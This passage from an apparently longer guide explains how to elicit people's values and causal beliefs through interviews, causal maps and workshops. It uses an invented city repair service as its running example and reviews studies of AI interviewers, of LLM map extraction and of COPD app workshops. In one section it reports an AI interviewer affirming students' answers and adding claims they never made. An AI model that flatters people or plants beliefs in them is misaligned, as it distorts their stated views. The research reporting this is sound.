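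Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, looked for the causes of these omissions. They asked students to list what they wanted from a poster for their room, showed them a longer list, and asked why they had missed so much. Of the 78 who gave a usable answer, about half said they had thought too narrowly, and about a third said they had not thought hard enough. The researchers then tested different prompts on 158 new MBA students. Students given blank lines listed 9.2 aims on average, compared with 12.7 for those given headings such as "personal costs" and "professional benefits". Giving students four examples helped much less, raising the average to about 10.5 after adjusting for the examples themselves. In a third experiment, directly challenging people to add more aims also worked, provided they were warned that important ones were missing.

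The facilitator should therefore begin with the open question, so that he hears the tenant's own words first. He can then go through headings such as her home, her money, her neighbours and the next few winters, and tell her that most people leave out things they care about. A printed list should come last, if at all. His notes should show which values came up at which stage.

### Whether the questions create the answers

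A tenant who ticks "privacy" on a list may have forgotten that she cared about it, or the list may have given her the idea. Psychologists such as Baruch Fischhoff (1991) have questioned whether people have preferences in the economist's sense of a stable ordering that follows logical rules. On complicated and unfamiliar matters, people may have only vague or even contradictory values, and small changes in wording can shift their answers a good deal. Carenini and Poole's *Constructed Preferences and Value-focused Thinking*, which considers what this research means for AI, describes human decision making as "inherently adaptive and constructive".

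Answers about repair scheduling might shift with the wording of the question, because hardly anyone has had to decide how many days of waiting a longer-lasting repair is worth. The facilitator could ask how much longer the tenant would wait for a repair that lasts, or how much sooner a crew would have to come before she accepted a patch. The first question draws attention to the leak coming back and the second to the wait, so her two answers may not agree, and neither wording is obviously neutral. Questions can also mislead by leaving out information. In *Valuing Environmental Resources*, Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic list missing information among the criticisms of surveys that ask people to put a money value on things such as wetlands.

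It is hard to separate people's values from the options they are given, as in the energy survey that Siebert and colleagues analysed. In 2020, 1,376 people in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân divided 100 points among six energy policies and could write down their reasons, which annotators coded for values. Of the 458 mentions of leadership, 349 came from reasons for the policy under which "the municipality takes the lead". Of the 391 mentions of self-determination, 305 came from reasons for letting residents do it themselves. People who valued leadership may have chosen the policy that offered it, or they may have taken the word from the policy's description. It is impossible to tell which from the survey.

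A facilitator can find out how much the questions affect the answers by changing the questions. The city could ask half of its tenants about lasting repairs first and the other half about patches first, and swap the order of the headings. It could then repeat the important questions a few weeks later in different words. The city can rely more on answers that stay the same across these changes. Where the answers change, it should record that the tenants have no settled view and avoid basing a precise weight on them. Small samples limit this check. With 15 tenants in each half, chance alone can easily produce a gap of up to about 36 percentage points between the groups (1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 15)), so only a very large effect of wording would stand out.

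Contradictions are also useful if the tenant gets to see them. *Eliciting Public Values for Complex Policy Decisions* describes two forums on long-term energy policy in West Germany, in which members of the public gave both intuitive judgements and answers for a formal model of their values. The two conflicted substantially, but the participants were eager to resolve the inconsistencies and did. Siebert and colleagues estimate the values of people whose stated reasons do not fit their choices. They give priority to the reasons, reasoning that someone who values a thing will treat it as a reason when deciding, and this brought their estimates closer to those of human evaluators. Interviewers have less need for such a rule, because the facilitator can point out the mismatch and ask about it.

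Retesting has limits, though. A tenant may repeat her answer because she remembers it, and one who has given up hoping for a decent flat may consistently ask for little. The 1999 article *Rethinking value elicitation for personal consequential decisions* argues that people discover their values best by choosing and experimenting, which formal analysis may not help them do. That is another reason for the city to go back to its participants after a trial period. It also seems reasonable to put more trust in the tenant's concern for her son's breathing, which she had before anyone asked her, than in her ten-day limit on waiting for a crew. She worked out that limit during the interview, and it may well change after she has lived with the system for a winter.

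### Interviews by language models

Long interviews are expensive, and a city with thousands of tenants may want a language model to do them. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) built a chat system that conducts interviews, but they limited its role. Researchers write the main questions. One part of the system checks whether an earlier answer covered the next question, a second rewords questions to fit what the person has said, and a third writes the follow-ups. All three use a small model that runs on the researchers' own server, so they did not have to send transcripts to an outside company, which could matter to tenants who talk about rent arrears or a child's illness.

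Guven and colleagues randomly assigned university students to this system or to one of two human interviewers with some training, and analysed 41 interviews about asking for help with academic work. Both groups used the same chat window, and the students knew whether they were talking to a person. A typical interview took about 28 minutes in both groups, but the AI system got answers to 31 questions on average, compared with 14 for the humans, and collected 65% more text. It took about three seconds to produce a question, while the humans took 39. Two coders rated a sample of the students' answers for specificity on a five-point scale. Answers to the AI system averaged 3.6, and answers to the humans averaged 3.8. With so few interviews, the true human advantage could be as large as 0.7 points, or there could be none.

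These results somewhat overstate how well the AI system compares with human interviewers. On the first day it repeated questions and once produced long passages unrelated to the interview, so the researchers discarded that day's four AI interviews and revised the system. The human interviewers also had to type, so they couldn't use voice and facial expression, which help to build trust. Five students in the AI group accounted for all 22 skipped questions, perhaps because a machine is easier to ignore or because the follow-ups became repetitive. *AInterviewer* (2026), a paper about the platform, reports the same experiment, so it adds no independent support.

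Laddering depends more on asking the right next question than on asking many. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, connected a commercial voice model to a prepared outline, had it interview 15 university students about their use of AI, and classified all 428 of its turns. The model asked for more detail or an example in only 21 turns (4.9%). It had instructions to ask one question at a time, but more than a quarter of the turns that contained a question contained at least two, and students often answered only the first. In a laddering interview, this system would probably have stopped at "they should come sooner".

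The system also tended to affirm people's answers and add claims of its own, which is particularly harmful in an interview about values and causal beliefs. When one student described how companies might use AI in training, it replied that this "could definitely speed up learning processes", which the student had not claimed. If a tenant said that quick repairs might help with damp, and the system replied that they would, that more certain belief could end up in her causal map as her own. Zhang and colleagues recommend that such systems praise the effort people put into an answer, not its content. They also suggest checking each question before the system speaks it, because written instructions were not enough.

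Five of the 15 students felt more comfortable or more willing to share because no person was watching or judging them, so a tenant might also find it easier to talk about debt with an AI. But some of them also put in less effort because no person was listening. One said, "I just didn't feel the need to delve deeper into all my answers". Another thought that a company using AI for interviews "didn't have time to sit down" with people, and tenants could easily think the same of the city. The study had no comparison group with human interviewers, and Zhang and colleagues present its percentages as a snapshot of one model from 2025. Newer models may ask better follow-ups, but that needs testing on interviews of this kind.

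Other reports reach broadly similar conclusions. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), which draws on two studies, recommends AI interviewers for short, focused and low-risk interviews, but warns of shallow follow-ups and of summaries that leave out relevant details. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (Tirumala, Jain and colleagues, 2025) adds errors in live transcription and a limited ability to detect emotion. It also describes follow-up questions by voice systems as uneven, even though three of its four authors work for a research company, VKL.

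The city could reasonably use a language model to collect accounts of recent repairs from several hundred tenants under the same headings. Human interviewers would conduct the interviews that involve laddering and trade-offs. Whoever codes the answers should work from the full transcripts rather than the model's summaries. Each tenant should be able to correct the resulting list of means and ends, as Keeney's executives could, before anyone draws a map from it.

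## Drawing one person's causal map

The facilitator has already learned a few of the tenant's causal beliefs from the interview. But laddering only traces a wish up to its purpose, so it tends to miss side effects and causes that she would never think to ask the city to change. A causal map adds these and gives the tenant a diagram she can correct.

### From a question to a diagram

The facilitator first draws a map of his own. Özesmi did this before his fieldwork in the Kızılırmak Delta, so that he would know his own assumptions and not let them influence the maps he drew with other people. The facilitator keeps that map to himself and explains the method with an example on another subject, because an example about repairs would give the tenant arrows to copy. *Fuzzy Cognitive Maps Of Local People Impacted By Dam Construction* describes interviews around Yusufeli, in north-eastern Turkey,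 where a new dam was going to flood people's villages. Özesmi showed the interviewees a map of how traffic accidents happen.

Next, the facilitator writes the focal question, which the whole map has to answer, at the top of a large sheet of paper. At Yusufeli, Özesmi asked what would raise or lower people's welfare during resettlement and how those things affected each other, and he drew "people's welfare" in the middle of the sheet. In the finished maps, very few other concepts had arrows coming in but none going out. Özesmi took this to mean that people saw little use in the existing systems, but asking about welfare with that concept already on the sheet would tend to produce the same pattern. The city's question has to mention speed, because the system may reward it, without hinting that speed is good or bad. It could be "What changes for tenants when the city finishes repairs sooner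 or later, and what else affects those things?"

The tenant then lists concepts until she has nothing to add. The facilitator can offer items from her list of means and ends, but he draws no arrows yet. Özesmi notes that one person can consider only 30 to 40 concepts in a session of 20 to 40 minutes, because the number of possible links grows quickly.

Each concept must be worded as something that can rise or fall. "The contractor" can do neither, so the facilitator asks the tenant what about the contractor makes a difference, and she says how much time he gives his crews. "Speed" can rise, but it might mean how soon a crew arrives or how fast it works, and these could have opposite effects on the repair. Negative wording causes trouble with the signs later, so the facilitator writes "warmth" rather than "lack of heating". Pyrko and Dörfler, following Kelly, word some concepts as contrasts.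 If the facilitator asks "A lasting repair rather than what?", the tenant may answer "Rather than a coat of paint", which tells him what the low end of the concept means to her.

She now draws arrows from causes to effects. She marks each arrow with a plus if the two concepts move in the same direction, or a minus if they move in opposite directions. She also says how strong each effect is, in words or as a number. She can still add concepts while she does this.

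Finally, the facilitator reads the map back to her and asks two questions about each arrow. "If the city finished jobs sooner and nothing else changed, would repairs wear out sooner? And if it finished them later, would they last longer?" She may say yes only to the first. A single signed arrow implies a yes to both, so he writes the exception beside it. In the delta, Özesmi ended an interview only when the participant was satisfied with the map. Interviews took an hour and a half on average, and one took four hours. The Yusufeli sessions averaged 56 minutes.

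Those Yusufeli maps came from married couples, mostly village heads and their spouses. Özesmi wanted both sexes to take part, and he reports that the women made about 30% of the contributions and agreed with what their husbands had said. But a joint map doesn't show which spouse holds which belief, or whether a wife would have drawn the same arrows on her own. If the tenant has a partner, each should draw a separate map.

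### Two maps of the same repair service

In this invented example, the tenant and the manager at the housing department have each drawn a map with the same four concepts. Speed (S) is how soon the city finishes a repair after a tenant requests it. Lasting quality (Q) is how long the repair holds, trust (T) is how much tenants trust the housing department, and health (H) is the tenants' health.

| Link | Tenant | Manager | Reason given |
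|---|---|---|---|
| S to Q | −0.5 | +0.5 | Tenant: crews in a hurry paint over mould. Manager: early repair stops damage spreading |
| S to T | +0.5 | +0.5 | Both: a quick repair shows that the city takes the report seriously |
| S to H | none | +0.6 | Manager: families spend less time with damp and broken heating |
| Q to H | +0.8 | none | Tenant: if the damp stays away, her son can breathe |
| Q to T | +0.5 | none | Tenant: people stop believing a landlord whose repairs fail |

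Both diagrams are fuzzy cognitive maps because their links carry weights between −1 and 1. "Fuzzy" means that one thing can cause another to a degree, and Panda, Adigun and Kosko (2026), in *The Agentic Leash*, define the weight as that degree. A map with n concepts fits into an n × n matrix E, in which the entry e_ij is the effect of concept i on concept j, so each row belongs to a cause and each column to an effect.

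| Tenant's matrix | S | Q | T | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Q | 0 | 0 | +0.5 | +0.8 |
| T | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| H | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

| Manager's matrix | S | Q | T | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.6 |
| Q | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| H | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An analyst can use such matrices to simulate a change or to compare people. For a map this small, multiplying the weights along a path is enough to show what the tenant expects. Speed affects health only through lasting quality, so its effect is −0.5 × 0.8 = −0.4, compared with +0.6 for the manager. Speed affects trust both directly (+0.5) and through quality (−0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25).

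The earlier calculation of each person's support for rewarding fast repairs used expected health effects of −0.2 for the tenant and +0.5 for the manager. Their maps give effects with the same signs but different sizes. Real participants could easily produce such a gap, since they estimate an overall effect in one question and separate steps in the other. The facilitator should show the tenant both figures, and the city shouldn't let a decision depend on the difference between −0.2 and −0.4.

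A zero in the matrix is ambiguous. The manager's map has no link from lasting quality to health, either because he thinks there is no effect or because the idea never came up. To separate the two cases, the facilitator can enter 0 only where the participant has said there is no effect, and leave a cell blank until the participant has been asked about that link. Otherwise an analyst may later mistake an oversight for a belief.

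### What a weight does not mean

The tenant's −0.5 is her judgement of how strong that arrow is relative to the others on her sheet. It does not mean that she sees a 50% chance that faster repairs will be worse, or that a job finished in half the time lasts half as long. Her weight has no units, whereas a measured effect would come from data and have units, such as extra asthma attacks for each week of damp. The weight also doesn't include delay, although she may expect trust to rise the same day and the mould to return only after a winter.

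The strength of a link is also different from her confidence in it. She could be certain that a quick visit pleases people a little, but unsure whether damp is the main cause of her son's attacks or one of several. Causal Map (2026) warns analysts that "strong evidence for a link is not evidence of a strong link". If the city wants to know how sure she is, the facilitator should ask separately and write the answer next to the weight.

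Many people find words easier than numbers, but someone then has to convert the words to numbers. At Yusufeli, Özesmi entered strong effects as 1, medium ones as 0.5 and weak ones as 0.25. On that scale, two medium links in a row multiply to 0.25, the same as one weak link. If he had spaced the levels evenly, at 1, 2/3 and 1/3, the result would have been about 0.44, which is stronger than a weak link. The participant has no part in this choice, although it can change the outcome of a simulation. It's also unclear whether one person's "strong" equals another's, so it's safest to compare weights only within one map.

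### Freehand, pairwise, from a list or from a recording

The tenant drew her arrows freehand, choosing which concepts to connect. The facilitator could instead have asked about every ordered pair of concepts, such as whether speed affects quality and whether quality affects speed. This takes n(n − 1) questions, which is 12 for four concepts and 380 for twenty. Özesmi mentions a small business owner whose map had 57 concepts and 87 links. Asking him about every pair would have taken 3,192 questions, and if his beliefs had stayed the same, he would have answered "no" to about 97% of them.

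Hodgkinson, Maule and Bown (2004) compared pairwise questioning with freehand drawing in *Causal Cognitive Mapping in the Organizational Strategy Field*. Pairwise questioning produced relatively elaborate maps, but participants found it harder and less engaging, and thought the results less representative. A facilitator who uses it to get a complete map may therefore get one that the participant thinks is less accurate.

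More recent experiments favour pairwise questions, though for a different purpose. Tatlidil, Sloman and colleagues (2025), in *A comparison of methods to elicit causal structure*, asked people online how everyday objects work. One group drew arrows between the parts of an object. The other answered questions such as whether a desk lamp's bulb would still give light if someone removed the outlet. The researchers then compared each person's links with a map that they had agreed on themselves and checked against expert knowledge. The hit rate is the share of true links that a person reported, and the false-alarm rate is the share of untrue links that they reported. The measure d′ combines them:

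d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A person who reports true and untrue links equally often scores 0.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Links per map | Average d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four kinds of lamp, drawing | 54% | 12% | 4.7 | 1.46 |
| Four kinds of lamp, pairwise | 75% | 18% | 7.0 | 2.14 |
| Ten other objects, drawing | 29% | 9% | 8.4 | 0.67 |
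| Ten other objects, pairwise | 54% | 23% | 21.8 | 0.92 |

The people who answered pairwise questions were better on average at telling true links from untrue ones, and they reported many more links of both kinds. For the ten other objects, which included a bicycle and a toilet, their advantage in telling links apart (d′) was small, and it was statistically clear for only three. Tatlidil and colleagues suspect that pairwise questions help because they make people consider links they would otherwise overlook. The drawing groups had no facilitator, and the researchers excluded 53 people from them who produced no usable maps, so drawing might have worked better with an interviewer present.

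These scores measure how well people describe a lamp. The repair service has no agreed map to score against, and the facilitator wants the tenant's beliefs even where they are wrong. If she reports an extra link when he asks about it directly, she may have believed it all along or only found it plausible once he suggested it. The complaint in Hodgkinson and colleagues' study that pairwise maps were less representative is more relevant here, although people could also misjudge how well a map represents them. As a reasonable compromise, the facilitator can let her draw freehand, then ask pairwise questions about the few concepts that might become a target or constraint, and mark the arrows she adds only after he asks.

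Giving everyone the same list of concepts makes their maps much easier to compare, but participants can then only describe the system in someone else's terms. In the delta, villagers mentioned more outside causes than NGO staff and government officials did, so a list compiled by officials could have left some of them out. Management researchers have argued about this for years, and *On trees and triviality traps* defends individual maps against a critic who wanted methods with at least some standardised component. The city can avoid much of the trade-off by running the first interviews without a list and building one from what those participants say.

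The remaining option is to code a map from a recording, as Özesmi did for four of the seven government officials in the delta. The coder looks for words such as "because" or "in order to" and writes down the concepts on either side. This suits a tenant who would rather talk than draw, but the map depends a good deal on the coder. Pyrko and Dörfler describe a study of Scotland's health service in which a novice coder first recorded about 35 statements per hour of interview, merging statements and leaving out those he thought irrelevant. After rereading the literature and redoing his maps from scratch twice, he recorded 70 to 100. Anyone who compares the size of two people's maps should therefore check that the same coder made both, with the same level of experience.

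Pyrko and Dörfler advise coders to keep the speaker's own words and to work from the sound recording, because tone of voice helps show what mattered to the person. They put the links they added themselves in a different colour. Whichever method the city uses, it needs to write down its conventions, because researchers code maps in many different ways and no single analysis suits them all, as Eden, Ackermann and Cropper (1992) point out in *The analysis of cause maps*.

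### Arrows that do not show a cause

People draw arrows for several reasons besides cause and effect. A tenant may have noticed that the flats with the most repair visits are also the dampest, and draw an arrow from visits to damp. The facilitator can test the arrow by asking her to imagine a change from outside: "If the city sent twice as many crews and nothing else changed, would there be more damp?" She will probably say no, and explain that old buildings are damper and so need more visits. The arrows should then run from the age of the building to damp, and from damp to repair visits. Tatlidil and colleagues based their pairwise questions on the same idea, that intervening on a cause must make a difference to its effect.

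An arrow may also join two names for the same thing. If "lasting quality" means that the fault does not come back, then "fewer repeat faults" cannot cause it. The facilitator asks the stakeholder whether she can imagine one changing while the other stays the same. If she can't, he merges them, because otherwise a simulation would count the same change twice. "Fewer repeat visits" might still be a separate concept, because visits could fall if tenants gave up reporting faults.

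Laddering produces another kind of false arrow. The tenant said she wants to know who comes in, and if he had asked why, she might have answered "because it's my home". That answer explains why she cares, but it doesn't describe a change in one thing raising or lowering another, so it belongs in the notes on her values.

Tidying the map can introduce errors too. Pyrko and Dörfler delete an arrow from A to C if the map already shows A leading to B and B to C, provided the direct arrow only summarises that chain. Tatlidil and colleagues did something similar automatically, which was safe because no part of their objects had both a direct and an indirect effect on another part. If the facilitator applied the rule mechanically to the tenant's map, he would delete the arrow from speed to trust, since speed already reaches trust through quality. The map would then show speed only damaging trust,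 although she believes its overall effect is positive. The facilitator should ask whether A would still affect C if B stayed the same before he deletes such an arrow. The tenant would say yes, because a prompt visit reassures people however long the repair lasts.

### Maps drawn by language models

If the city collects accounts from several hundred tenants, it may want to use a language model to turn the transcripts into maps, but in 2024 researchers had trouble even scoring such maps. In *Soft Measures for Extracting Causal Collective Intelligence*, Berijanian, Dork and colleagues (2024) collected 318 short passages from research on social and ecological problems. For 20 of them, the researchers and several small language models each listed the causal links, and human raters repeatedly chose the better of two lists. The team then checked whether automatic similarity measures ranked the lists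 in the same order. The best measure had a correlation of only 0.415 with the human rankings, and the standard one, which requires exact matches, had a correlation of 0.016. These figures describe the scoring methods, not the models' accuracy, but the team's examples show what could go wrong. For a passage about mussels settling on wind-turbine structures, one faulty answer had the mussels increasing the turbines, and another had the turbines reducing the mussels.

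By 2026 the method had become more systematic. Panda and colleagues give a model three sets of instructions. The model first lists every noun in a text and replaces each pronoun with what it refers to. It then keeps only the nouns that can rise or fall and have causal connections to others. Finally, it checks every pair of these concepts for a connecting verb and quotes the passage as evidence for a link. For one paragraph of a newspaper essay about AI by Henry Kissinger and two co-authors, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced a map with five concepts and six links, while a person's map had four concepts and five links. In simulation, the concepts that the two maps shared settled into the same repeating cycle.

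That result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence because maps with different links can produce the same cycle, and the test used one text and one human map. When Panda and colleagues gave the whole essay and the same instructions to two models, Gemini found 15 concepts and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 found 20. The combined map had 24, so the two had only 11 in common. The researchers warn that without such instructions models confuse negative links with positive ones and invent links, and that answers may differ from run to run.

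Guidance doesn't prevent every mistake with signs. Panda and colleagues report a negative link from "lack of citations" to "difficulty discerning truth", and support it with a sentence saying that the lack makes it difficult to discern truth. By their own definition the link should be positive, because more of one means more of the other. The facilitator's rule about avoiding negative wording would have made this mistake less likely.

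The system also sets each link's weight according to the verb in the text. A tenant who says that rushing "ruins" repairs might therefore get a stronger link than a neighbour who says it "affects" them, even if both would have chosen the same number. Because these weights partly reflect how people talk, the city would do better to ask people for the weights directly.

Ordinary speech also leaves things out. In an earlier paper, *Causal Autoencoder-like Generation of Feedback Fuzzy Cognitive Maps with an LLM Agent* (2025), Panda, Adigun and Kosko had Gemini 2.5 Pro describe a map in words and then rebuild the map from the description. The original map, about depression, had 14 concepts and 180 links. The model recovered 178 of the links from a stilted description that went through them in detail. When it first rewrote the description to sound natural, the rebuilt map lost many of the weaker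 links. "Loss of appetite" also became "appetite", and its link to fatigue changed from +0.8 to −0.8. The meaning is the same, but an analyst who matched concepts by name would see a disagreement. A map made from a transcript of tenants talking naturally therefore probably lacks some of their weaker beliefs.

A model can also produce far too many concepts. In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026), researchers coded interviews with 21 survivors of firearm violence for topics, not causal links. The human coders started with 41 codes, while two small models produced an average of 3,072 before any grouping. The models' counts ranged from as few as 98 with whole interviews to as many as 16,000 with paired chunks of text. The best runs did cover all 11 of the humans' final codes. How a transcript is divided can greatly affect the number of concepts, so the city would have to settle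 on a method before comparing tenants.

The models in these studies are older or smaller than the best ones now available, which may make fewer mistakes. *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (2026) ranks cloud-based and local models on extracting causal diagrams from text, which it describes as among the more demanding tasks for language models. For now, it is sensible to have a model propose links and quote the words that support each one, then have a person check each link's direction and sign. The tenant should still see the result, because even when a quotation supports an arrow, only she can confirm that the arrow shows what she meant.

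### Drawing the map twice

The city should know whether the tenant would draw a different map next month before it relies on this one. Tatlidil and colleagues conclude from their experiments that people may not carry fixed causal maps and may construct them in response to the method. Different people used each method, so the experiments do not show how much one person's map would change between sessions. The Scottish coder's revisions show that maps can also change when the interview stays the same.

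The city can test this by asking some participants to draw a second map a few weeks later, with a different facilitator and without seeing the first. The comparison should count only links that appear in at least one of the maps, because most possible links are absent from both and counting them inflates the agreement. Suppose a tenant draws 30 links among 20 concepts each time, and not one link is the same. The two maps still agree on 320 of the 380 possible links, or 84%. If she instead repeats 20 of her 30 links, 40 links appear in at least one map and 20 of those appear in both, which is 50% agreement.

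Some changes between sessions will reflect a real change in belief. A tenant whose bathroom ceiling has stayed dry since a quick repair has good reason to revise her link from speed to quality, so the facilitator should ask what happened between sessions. He should also concentrate on the links that could change the design. If the tenant's speed-to-quality link is negative both times but its weight moves from −0.3 to −0.7, the city can still record that she expects rushed repairs to fail sooner. If the sign changes and she can't say why, the city should record that she has no settled view.

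## Running a workshop

Neither the tenant's map nor the housing manager's contains a feedback loop, a chain of causes that leads back to its starting point. A workshop may reveal one, because each participant knows a different part of the repair service. In this invented session, the tenant says that damp returns within weeks when a crew paints over it. The scheduler explains that returning faults join the same queue as new ones. A crew leader then admits that his crew skips the drying time when the queue is long. A longer queue therefore leads to hurried work, which brings faults back and makes the queue longer still.

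This loop could change what the city decides to reward, because counting only finished jobs can make hurrying look helpful even when it makes the queue grow. Suppose tenants report 100 new faults a week. If careful crews finish 110 jobs and 5% fail and come back, the queue shrinks by 4.5 jobs a week (110 − 100 − 5.5). If hurried crews finish 125 jobs but 25% come back, the queue grows by about six (100 + 31.25 − 125).

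A group session can also remind people of things they would have forgotten in an interview, much as the master list did for the students in Bond and colleagues' study. But it is weaker evidence of what each person believes than separate interviews are, because some of the people who agree to a link in a workshop may just be going along with whoever spoke first.

Most workshops of this kind come from group model building, in which people who know a problem build a model of it together. *Introduction to Community-Based System Dynamics* (Hovmand, 2014) reports that organisers have mostly used this method with middle and senior managers in companies and government. Community-based system dynamics extends the method to the people who live with the problem. It runs over several projects, and the community does more of the modelling in each one. Hovmand considers a project a failure if participants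 are no more involved at the end than they were at the start. A single evening with tenants could hardly meet that standard, which is one more reason for the city to bring them back after a trial period.

### A plan for one session

The following plan is for a three-hour workshop with eight participants. The steps are in the order commonly used in group model building, but the timings are only a suggestion.

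| Time | Step | What participants do | What the facilitator keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 min | Opening | Read what they can still change, and see the method used on another subject | Questions he could not answer |
| 15 min | Silent work | Write causes and effects of longer and shorter waits on cards | The cards, numbered rather than named |
| 30 min | Sharing | Read out one card each in turn, and ask what words mean without arguing yet | All the cards, on the wall |
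| 45 min | Linking | Propose arrows between cards, with a sign and a reason | Each arrow, its reason and any objection |
| 15 min | Break | | |
| 30 min | Finding loops | Trace arrows in pairs until they return to where they began | The loops, each with a label |
| 30 min | Review | Hear the map read back, then privately mark the arrows they reject | The marked sheets and a photograph |

Browne and Nabavi's *If this, then that, then what?* offers useful prompts for the silent step. Each person starts from one change and writes down a likely first consequence, then imagines where it could lead if things got better, stayed about the same or got worse. A manager who believes in fast repairs would therefore have to write down at least one way those repairs could do harm.

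To label a loop, participants count its minus signs. A loop with an even number, or none, is reinforcing, so it amplifies a change, while a loop with an odd number is balancing and works against the change. The loop from the queue to hurried work and returning faults has no minus signs, so it is reinforcing. A balancing loop runs beside it, because crews who hurry also finish more jobs, which shortens the queue. The manager had the balancing loop in mind, and the tenant had part of the reinforcing one. The diagram can't show which loop is stronger, because that depends on amounts such as the share of repairs that fail.

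Facilitators often put a small starting diagram on the wall, which system dynamicists call a seed structure. Hovmand, Brennan and Chalise, in *Whose Model is it Anyway?*, say it should fit how participants see the problem, and that its wording may have to differ between groups. In their example, people without a bank account are "unbanked" from the customers' side and "non-customers" to a bank manager. The city's seed could be a single card that reads "people waiting for a repair" for tenants and "open work orders" for staff. The two counts may differ, since one work order can cover a leak that three families are waiting to have fixed.

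### Who holds the pen

Whoever turns the conversation into cards and arrows decides how participants' views are recorded. If a tenant says "they don't care about us" and the facilitator is writing the cards, he chooses whether to put down "crew effort", "respect for tenants" or nothing. He may also misunderstand words that seem plain to him. Hovmand, Brennan and Chalise point out that "bottom-up" means simulating individual actors to a modeller, but grass-roots action to a community group. It is sensible for participants to write the cards and for the facilitator to draw the arrows, reading each arrow aloud before he moves on.

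Changes made to a map after the workshop can matter even more. Hovmand and colleagues distinguish edits that still leave the map the participants' own from edits that need their consent. In the repair example, the distinction would work like this.

| Edit | Example | Do participants need to agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Moving concepts on the page | "Queue" goes in the middle | No |
| Joining two maps and keeping every link | The crews' links join the tenants' | No, provided the shared concepts mean the same thing |
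| Removing concepts or links | "Who has a key" goes, to make the map readable | Yes |
| Adding equations or numbers | 25% of hurried repairs fail | Yes |

Hovmand and colleagues argue that the result can no longer be called the participants' model if participants have not understood and consented to edits like the last two. They don't expect people to approve every equation, just as most of us leave the details of a car repair to a mechanic, but they want an explicit agreement on who makes such judgements and by what rules. They developed this framework largely from their own projects and did not test whether it protects participants' influence.

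Hovmand describes how, without such an agreement, officials can base a policy on a computer simulation that has little to do with the causal map a community drew, while both sides believe the community informed the policy. The city's data team could do this without meaning to, for instance by simulating only the balancing loop because the department has no figures on returning faults. To prevent this, the team should bring the simulation back to the participants with a list of everything it has removed from their map or added to it.

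### The COPD workshops

The Dutch research organisation TNO used several of these steps to work out how an AI system should behave. Ziegfeld and colleagues chose Aerial, an app that patients with COPD use at home. It estimates the risk of a flare-up from a 12-item questionnaire and measurements of blood oxygen, lung function and temperature. Its advice ranges from breathing techniques to contacting a health professional immediately. Sending patients to the doctor too readily adds to the pressure on health care, but waiting too long causes them to suffer.

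The team first talked to a general practitioner (GP), a GP's assistant, a pharmacist and two patients, whose main concern was responsibility. The team then wrote three scenarios about this and tried them out in a two-hour pilot with three of TNO's own staff. Participants received a summary of the app and a list of common health-care values. For each scenario, they spent five minutes alone writing what the app should do and which considerations mattered, then shared their answers. One said that a patient "shouldn't be sent to the doctor for every cough". They also debated whether a smoker with worse symptoms should get more appointments than a non-smoker who looks after himself.

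The participants found it hard to name values. They mostly gave examples, which the facilitator rephrased as values and checked with them where he could. The researchers later sorted the material into ten values: trustworthiness, patient autonomy, patient well-being, sustainable health care, responsibility, pressure on health care, privacy, transparency, fairness and tradition. The people who ran the session influenced this list considerably. Responsibility was the theme of all three scenarios, and one participant defended smokers' right to privacy after the facilitator asked whether the app should take smoking into account. The pilot shows that the format gets people talking, but it can't show what patients value because the participants were three TNO employees.

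For the next workshop, the researchers picked three of the ten values: autonomy, well-being and pressure on health care. They used published research to break each one down into measurable factors, such as pain or stress, in what designers call a value hierarchy. The participants were a pharmacist, a paediatric nurse and a rehabilitation doctor who also has COPD, all recruited through the team's own networks. The session was planned to last two and a half hours and had five steps:

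1. Each participant chose the relevant factors from a set of cards, wrote any missing ones on blank cards, and explained a personal top three. The group then agreed on a joint top three.
2. The group placed these three along an arrow in order of importance, with wider gaps for bigger differences.
3. Each factor had a five-point scale. The group put coloured chips on every point to show which advice would be acceptable there: green for care at home without medication, yellow for self-treatment with medication, and red for contacting a professional that day.
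4. The group looked at combinations of factors and changed the chips where necessary. In an earlier pilot, for example, moderate pain had called for medication, but for a doctor if the patient was not taking prescribed medicines.
5. The facilitator asked about exceptions, such as a pandemic.

The blank cards were useful because they let participants add shortness of breath, which was missing from the researchers' set and ended up in the top three. The set included pain, but participants said that pain is usually less relevant in COPD. There was no scale for shortness of breath, so they used the one for urgency, whose labels they thought fitted.

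When factors pointed to different advice, the group wanted the most cautious advice to prevail. With r = 1 for care at home, 2 for medication and 3 for contacting a professional, the rule for three factors is:

advice = max(r₁, r₂, r₃)

The participants said they preferred to be "on the safe side", but the rule has consequences they may not have noticed. It makes the ranking from step 2 irrelevant, because the least important factor can trigger a referral as easily as the most important one. Each added factor also makes referrals more common. If each factor alone would send 10% of users to a professional, and the factors were independent, three would send 27% (1 − 0.9³) and ten would send 65%.

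Those referrals would add to the pressure on health care, one of the three values the session was meant to specify. Yet the participants refused to let a staff shortage affect the advice, because they felt it should not limit a patient's care. They also said shortages are uncommon in COPD care, and one said the situation would be entirely different for cancer. Ziegfeld and colleagues accept that the answers might change if shortages arose. A principle that patients come before staffing problems would belong in the system as a constraint, but a belief that shortages are rare is a factual claim that could become outdated. The facilitator could have separated the two by asking, "If half the lung specialists left next year, would you still say this?"

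The paper first lists the final three factors as shortness of breath, lifestyle and adherence to therapy, but later says that the group left lifestyle out because it overlapped with adherence. A developer working from the paper would not know whether to include lifestyle. The choice matters because lifestyle was the factor most likely to bring smoking into the advice, and the pilot participants had argued about smoking. A dated photograph of the finished board, signed off by the group, would have shown which factors the group chose.

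### Mapping a welfare system already in use

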